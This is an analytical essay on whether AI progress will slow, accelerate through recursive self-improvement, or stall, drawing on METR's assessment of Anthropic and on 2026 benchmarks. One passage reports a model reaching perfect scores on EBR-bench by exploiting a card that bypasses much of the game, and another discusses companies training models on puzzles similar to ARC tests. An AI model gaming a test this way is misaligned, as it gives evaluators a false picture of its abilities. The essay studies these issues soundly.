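Around the end of 2024, many people thought pretraining had reached its limit. Redwood Research found this understandable, since neither GPT-4.5 nor xAI's Grok 3 seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI then "quietly retired" GPT-4.5. The prediction proved largely right for pretraining at OpenAI over the next year, but AI as a whole kept improving quickly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining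 loss then began to fall again.

When one input stopped producing worthwhile gains, companies found another, and forecasts that assume they will keep using the same methods will miss such changes. But in 2024 they had a good substitute on which they had spent very little. A shortage of money or chips would be harder to overcome by switching methods, because pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long reasoning all use both.

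A better reply is that the cost of a given capability is falling. Matching GPT-2 is now about 600 times cheaper than in 2019. Meta told investors in October that its AI system, Muse, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Such savings let a company with a fixed number of chips serve the same customers and keep most of its capacity for research. They do not guarantee better frontier models, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency gains mainly benefit smaller ones. But cheaper AI can also bring in the revenue that investors are waiting for.

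Much of the compute for the next two years is already on order. At the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that the next large step in model size will come from Google and Anthropic around the start of 2027, because Google's newest chips can efficiently run models with tens of trillions of parameters. There probably won't be enough of Nvidia's equivalent chips until late 2028 or 2029.

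Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, chips, energy and data can all stay on trend until 2030, and names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible threats. But Epoch's May 2026 newsletter calls the growth in compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It still argues that there is no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, since companies could keep adding chips even if their budgets stopped growing, and could keep training new models on the chips they have. Redwood Research also expects slower growth in compute to take perhaps two or three years to slow AI progress, so if compute growth slows in 2029, the effect on new models might not be clear until 2031 or 2032.

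## The case that AI will speed up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a slowdown because they assume that compute, rather than labor, limits the discovery of better methods. People who expect an acceleration think labor matters more than this forecast assumes, and that AI companies will soon have far more of it because their models can do the work. A better model helps researchers find improvements sooner, those improvements go into the next model, and that model helps even more. The full version of this loop, in which models build their successors with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

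### How the loop could sustain itself

Suppose AI models do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips, and only research labor limits their progress. A discovery that doubles software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. These researchers will double efficiency again in less time only if the second doubling takes less than twice as much work as the first. That is uncertain, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

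The quantity r describes how quickly the work gets harder. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers are there to do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

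If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last one, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 19% more time. These small differences compound over ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Work compared with the last doubling | Time compared with the last doubling | Ten doublings, if the first takes four months |
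|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38x | 19% more | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 2x | the same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78x | 11% less | 25 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in about 37 months. That is impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to end the process.

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Suppose inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.32 doublings. If efficiency doubles every year, r is 1/1.32, or 0.76. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, r is 1.96. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency growth at between twofold and sixfold a year, so with these figures r could easily be above or below 1.

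### What a shortage of compute does to the loop

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labor and compute for experiments are about equally important:

pace of research = √(labor × compute for experiments)

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI workforce makes research only 1.41 times as fast. At r = 1.2, each doubling still takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, so it takes 26% more time instead of 11% less. Ten doublings take more than 11 years instead of 25 months. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

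The bottleneck could be even tighter. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would still take a third of the original time to finish it. The bottleneck could also be looser, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need. It would disappear if the compute needed for every experiment fell in step with software efficiency, but that seems unlikely for methods that researchers can test properly only at the scale of the largest models.

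Better models also bring in revenue that companies can use to buy more chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This second loop depends on customers and chip factories, so it is slower than a loop that needs only software, and is subject to all the limits on the supply of compute.

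### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and together worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

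METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is that Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

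When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The public models alone could support the view that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at their old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He was more surprised by how many people the result surprised, including METR, than by the result itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had also expected less, which makes it less likely that its staff simply found what they were looking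 for.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is much less sure what started the acceleration in late 2025, when other factors probably contributed. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One of them may have nothing to do with AI, since dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favored explanation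 appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Anthropic's estimate is similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

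The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Before going public in November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about an early warning threshold, finding that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed it. The review agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

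### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if the extra code were just as good, research would not go eight times faster, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else makes up the rest, eight times more code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa (2026), at METR, tried several standard economic models, and in all of them the gain per researcher from coding agents was more than twofold. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

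Surveys of researchers give figures of a similar size or larger. In a July note, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around fourfold, from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, and around twofold, from METR's own research, but urges caution about both. Four of 18 people in the Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

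By Cotra's calculation, though, a doubling in the pace of progress would require gains much larger than twofold for each researcher:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If each normally supplies half the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Methods depend on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
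3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the gain in labor must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it must now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their gain at about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation could have produced a wide range of answers, and in May METR distrusted people's estimates of their own productivity.

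### Evidence that the effect is small or absent

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI tools doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should have a large effect at other companies with models almost as good. It cites figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools and tokens by about 900% since July. Code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

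A flat count of experiments is what we would expect if researchers had run short of compute. They may also be choosing or designing their experiments better, which would be real progress that the count doesn't measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall much faster in 2026, though gw attributes this to two years of ordinary human research being applied to a model all at once.

The tokens also cost money. dprkay reads an OpenAI graph as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the tokens really cost OpenAI a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings.

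METR's finding that AI still needs human help with the most important parts of model training is compatible with a large speed-up. A person who chooses the ideas and checks the results can work much faster with an agent that does the engineering, even if the agent would fail alone. The finding is a bigger problem for the simple model of the loop, in which AI does all the research. The part of the work that people still have to do limits the total speed-up. If that part used to take a fifth of their time, research can become at most five times as fast, however good the models are at the rest.

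### Reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that the large-scale reinforcement learning that sped up OpenAI in 2024 simply reached Anthropic in late 2025. At both companies, progress was roughly steady before the break and roughly steady after it. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before its break, so it is also faster now, and it has overtaken OpenAI.

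This reading explains why progress across the industry has sped up only once. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as in 2023. But Epoch AI's estimates of the pace since 2024 have stayed between 14 and 17 points a year, up from about 6 to 8.

The scores of Anthropic's earlier models complicate this explanation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reinforcement learning, since the two models had nearly identical pretraining losses. Both models came out before the break, about eight months apart. That is a rate of 15 points a year, which was Anthropic's normal pace at the time, so reinforcement learning was already contributing to progress during the slower period. For nostalgebraist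 to be right, Anthropic must have greatly expanded or improved its reinforcement learning in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but more reinforcement learning still could have, because a company can give it a larger share of the same total compute. dprkay thinks that share is now very high and may be impossible to double again. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

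Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations.

| Data | If reinforcement learning arrived late | If AI sped up the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning compute for each Anthropic model | Rises steeply just before the break | Rises about as fast as before |
| Points gained from a fixed amount of reinforcement learning | Grow at the old rate | Grow faster than before |
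| Efficiency of pretraining methods | Improves at the old rate | Improves faster |
| Research teams working without the newest models | Almost as fast as other teams | Much slower |
| Capability scores in 2027 | Keep rising at the new pace, then slow down | Keep the new pace or accelerate again |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR some of this data, including how much compute it used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. METR therefore knew how much Anthropic had expanded reinforcement learning and still guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration. For anyone who trusts METR's judgment, this is the best reason to doubt nostalgebraist's explanation, at least for the past few months.

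Each explanation may be right about a different period. Cotra reads METR as saying that a mix of causes may have started the speed-up, while AI is the main reason it has continued. Reinforcement learning could have started the speed-up in late 2025, and the resulting better models could then have helped keep progress from slowing. Anthropic could test this by publishing the rows on compute and efficiency, even without units, since the dates when the trends changed would still be informative.

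### Whether the loop is strong enough to run away

Some forecasters expect the decisive period very soon. Pachocki wrote in November that AI could conceivably bring a rapid run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

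In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. His main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. Companies must multiply their resources just to maintain the pace, and may soon need better AI to do so. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, so impressive scores bring much smaller gains in practice. He says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

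A loop can be far too weak to run away and still matter. Call its strength the number of further doublings of efficiency that each doubling brings about through the extra research it allows. In the model above, the strength is r when labor is the only limit and r/2 when compute matters equally. Progress runs away if the strength exceeds 1. Below that, if chips and other outside inputs keep growing steadily, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by a fixed amount:

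pace with the loop = pace without it / (1 − strength)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace permanently without any further acceleration. METR's finding could therefore be correct, and the rise due entirely to AI, without an explosion following. If Naam's measure works the same way, his estimate means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI alone accounts for a rise of about 80%. Naam published his essay six weeks before METR's assessment, and argued partly that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He could reply that much of the rise is a one-off benefit of adopting good coding agents, which will fade as the easy improvements run out.

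Another reason for doubt is that some innovations help more as compute grows, which can make r look larger than it is. A software-only explosion would happen too fast for companies to add many chips, so these innovations would help less than they did in the past. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts saves a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Counting the full factor of 4 as a gain from research would include the effect of the extra compute.

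Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare their newest methods with fairly recent ones, so they do not keep counting the growing benefits of old inventions. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

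The correction matters unless r is well above the threshold. A 3.3-fold gain is 1.74 doublings and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.32, so r falls by about 24%, enough to take an r of 1.2 below the threshold, to 0.91. Davidson expects companies to measure their progress every few months, which would shrink the error because compute grows less between measurements. The error may be larger in estimates of r based on public data, which often span a decade in which compute grew enormously. He wants AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the old level of compute, so that outsiders can calculate r without this error.

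## The case that current methods will stop short of general intelligence

The forecasts of a slowdown and of a runaway acceleration both assume that current methods would keep leading towards AGI if companies had enough compute and research. Several prominent researchers reject this assumption because they think today's models lack an ability that more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will not supply. They disagree about what that ability is, so they predict different failures. Three tests from 2026 provide evidence about these predictions.

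### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what its actions will cause. They have succeeded because "language is easy", he said at Davos in January 2026, according to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). A system that cannot predict consequences cannot plan, so LeCun expects language models to make poor agents, especially in the physical world. He points to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. LeCun has argued this for years and showed no sign of softening at Davos. He left Meta in November 2025, partly over its exclusive focus on language models, and founded a company that trains world models on video. (He also objects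 to the concept of AGI, which is a separate argument.)

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a milder position at the same meeting. He thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", in areas such as long-term memory and learning from a few examples, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a founding text for those who believe in scaling compute, but he is critical of language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what would happen, and that they have no goal in the world against which to judge their actions. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. This extends the essay's argument against building human knowledge into AI, since text is another form of that knowledge. Reinforcement learning partly addresses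 his objection, because it gives models goals and lets them learn from results. But that learning stops when training ends, so on his view a released model still will not improve with experience.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was once among the strongest supporters of scaling, but told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100. If he is right, models should score highly on familiar kinds of problem and fail surprisingly on slightly different ones.

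Patel's own complaint is that models do not learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of them because they lack fundamental capabilities. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In December, again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI companies have little reason to train models in advance to use Excel or a web browser if the models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

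His position had not changed by August 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and writes notes for the next beginner, who adds to them for the one after. None of them will play well at the first attempt, however many came before, because at some point experience has to change the player's own brain. A model that passes notes from one session to the next has the same limitation, because its parameters do not change.

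Sutskever agrees with Patel about this, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei has said that continual learning, as researchers call it, may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that methods for updating a model's parameters after release may be closer than people assume. In August, Patel was still describing continual learning as something that had yet to happen.

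### Learning a board game by playing it

On 1 July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which a model repeatedly plays the first five days of Earthborne Rangers, a mostly card-based wilderness adventure game. Epoch chose the game because it is complex but obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized it. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

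GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all three stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Their main weakness was managing "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. A day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player choosing at random loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, so they had fewer than eight rounds a day to complete objectives, about half as many as the expert.

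Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. The models completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice. Epoch concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", which is close to Sutskever's claim.

This result lasted about two months. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to a summary on Benjamin Ou's staff page at Epoch AI. It had found a card that lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue. The best of the 13 people Epoch tested over the summer had used the same card. Epoch has since banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

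High scores alone do not show learning, since a better model may simply start at a higher level. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore describes a separate learning score:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs with no practice

Both terms in the learning score use the better of two attempts, so luck raises them equally. In July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the experiment, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch now runs most experiments only five times, so the exact gains are uncertain, but models now improve at this game with practice.

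The test's setup may partly explain the poor results in July. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, concluded that the setup held the models back. During a long game, software periodically condenses the history into a summary. Making it do this more often raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as the expert's advice had.

Patel could accept all these results, because the models still learn only through notes and summaries. Notes suit a card game, where much of the skill is facts and plans that a player can write down, but they would help much less with learning the saxophone. Epoch also found that 18 playthroughs brought little more improvement than ten, as one would expect if notes soon stop helping. But Epoch stopped these longer runs on 22 September, the day ARC Prize listed its first results for Opus 5.5, so Opus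 5.5, the best learner, may never have been tested in one.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of tests, wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out a new situation for itself. Each of its 135 games shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and offers a few possible actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

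The scoring compares the player with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this formula for each level:

score = (actions a typical successful person needs / actions the AI needs)²

An AI that completes a level in twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for that level. The test stops an AI when it has taken five times as many actions as a person, and completing a level at that limit scores 4%. Later levels count more.

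At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so that model must have failed levels worth at least seven eighths of the total. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but an average person would not score 100%.

OpenAI's models improved very quickly:

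| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz quotes the last standard score from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the perfect score, along with 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

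The two setups differ in what the model can retain. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI complained in July that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and cut off old history, making it hard for the model to learn over time. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

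The adapted setup is the better comparison with people, who don't forget their own thoughts after every move. The standard scores are still useful because they show how much a model loses when it has to rely on notes. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved and 54.8% without. This supports Patel's view that notes are a poor substitute for memory, though the better memory here was still text or stored reasoning, not a change in the model's parameters.

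The test result counts more against LeCun's argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A language model can therefore build a world model and plan with it, at least when the world is a grid whose rules never change, but the test does not cover LeCun's claim about the physical world.

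ARC Prize does not regard the result as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The people in the study received about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Simple questions and consistent answers

The third test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task.

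The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, which consisted of four versions of a question, a model had to answer each version correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models passed 86% of families on average.

Random errors explain part of this fall. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only 61% of the families. The real models did better because some of their errors were not random. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which suggests that it did not lack the ability altogether.

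The exam does not show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the full set. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so the study did not measure how many of the families they would pass. They would pass about 21% if their mistakes were independent, though they might well do better.

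It reports that about 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose the questions, people did best on visual tasks and worst on mathematics and language, while the reverse was true of models. Longer reasoning hardly improved the models' visual performance. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

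This pattern fits LeCun's claim that language is the easy part. Sutskever can cite the 8% of wrong answers in which a model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle. But the visual weakness may not last. OpenAI's best score for consistency in vision rose from 74% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, although both figures are uncertain by about ten points because there were only 51 visual families.

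### Whether barriers fall or only benchmarks

On one reading of this record, models keep passing the barriers that critics name. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, while Chollet had expected this to take about a year. EBR-bench found no learning in July and clear learning by October. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed her January predictions of what AI could not do in 2026. By early March, her time horizon forecast already looked too conservative.

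The opposite reading is that companies achieve high scores on each benchmark without giving models the ability it was supposed to measure. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. Even allowing for that setup being unfavourable, a near-perfect score on one test of general intelligence did not carry over to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies beat the earlier tests, deliberately or not, by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It cites as evidence a Gemini model that used the series' private number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

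The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Its private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which makes this harder, but a company could generate thousands of games of the same general type. Companies do not publish their training environments, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The benchmark record is also biased, because benchmarks depend on automatic scoring, as reinforcement learning does. The barriers that researchers can measure most easily are therefore the ones companies can most easily train models to overcome.

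Critics have sometimes been right about what models lacked but wrong about how long they would lack it. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that in March 2026 even the newest models still did poorly on the first ARC test if they could not reason before answering. People who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would not solve such puzzles were therefore correct, but companies then added long reasoning, and models solved them. The same could happen with continual learning. If a company finds a good way to update a model's parameters while it works, Patel will have been right that models needed this, but progress may continue without a pause.

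The evidence therefore does little to support LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. The narrower claims have held up better, since none of these tests showed a model accumulating skill over months or learning something it could not write down.

### What a fair test would be

A fair test has to distinguish an ability from preparation for the test, and secrecy helps. Epoch AI does not reveal which game its *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses, and it withholds the prompts, positions and transcripts. But once the first results appear, companies know what kind of test it is and can prepare for it, so the most informative scores are the ones existing models get on the first day.

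Researchers could then compare first-day scores across a series of new tests that people find equally hard. Those scores should rise from one test to the next if models are becoming more general. If companies are only preparing for known tests, scores should start near zero on each new test and then rise quickly. ARC Prize is already considering its next benchmark, but that test may cover open-ended invention, which would make its first-day scores hard to compare with those of March 2026.

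Testing Patel's claim requires measuring improvement, as Epoch's learning score does, but on real work and over a much longer period. A company could put an AI system in the same job as several new employees for six months and have managers grade everyone's work without knowing who did it. Comparing the system with a second copy whose notes are erased every day would show how much of any improvement came from experience. The job should include skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging what a particular client will accept.

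For LeCun, the equivalent would be a robot in a kitchen it has never seen. He and his opponents would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because both sides could claim to have been right if the system that succeeded combined a language model with a world model trained on video.

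## Whether skills learned in training carry over to other tasks

Companies can most easily train models on mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. This training may also make models better at law, medicine and office work. If it doesn't, companies will have to pay for data and training environments in every field where they want models to improve.

### Scores on different tests rise together

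A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Principal component analysis shows how much of this variation a single number can capture. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. If k tests all have a correlation of r with one another, its share of the total variance is:

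share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four unrelated tests, the first component captures only 25% of the variance. With four tests that correlate at 0.9, it captures 92.5%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest mathematics, so it looks like a measure of general capability. Epoch estimated many missing scores from similar models, which could itself make the tests look more alike.

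Other studies give higher figures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component captured 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that put the share at 66%. In tests of human intelligence, where psychologists call this component *g*, the share is usually 40% to 60%. These percentages depend on which tests and models a study includes, so they do not show that AI models have a more general intelligence than people.

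Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He suggests that the general factor began to split when reasoning models arrived, because they improved more at mathematics than at recalling facts. That is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still typically explain about 60% of the variance.

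### Why a shared factor does not prove a shared ability

Scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them have nothing in common. Suppose a company has one team working on mathematics and another on law. Each team raises its score by ten points a year, and each model's two scores vary independently around that trend, with a standard deviation of five points. Among models released evenly over four years, the two scores correlate at 0.84, entirely because both teams made progress over time. The correlation falls to 0.08 among models released within the same six months.

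Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order.

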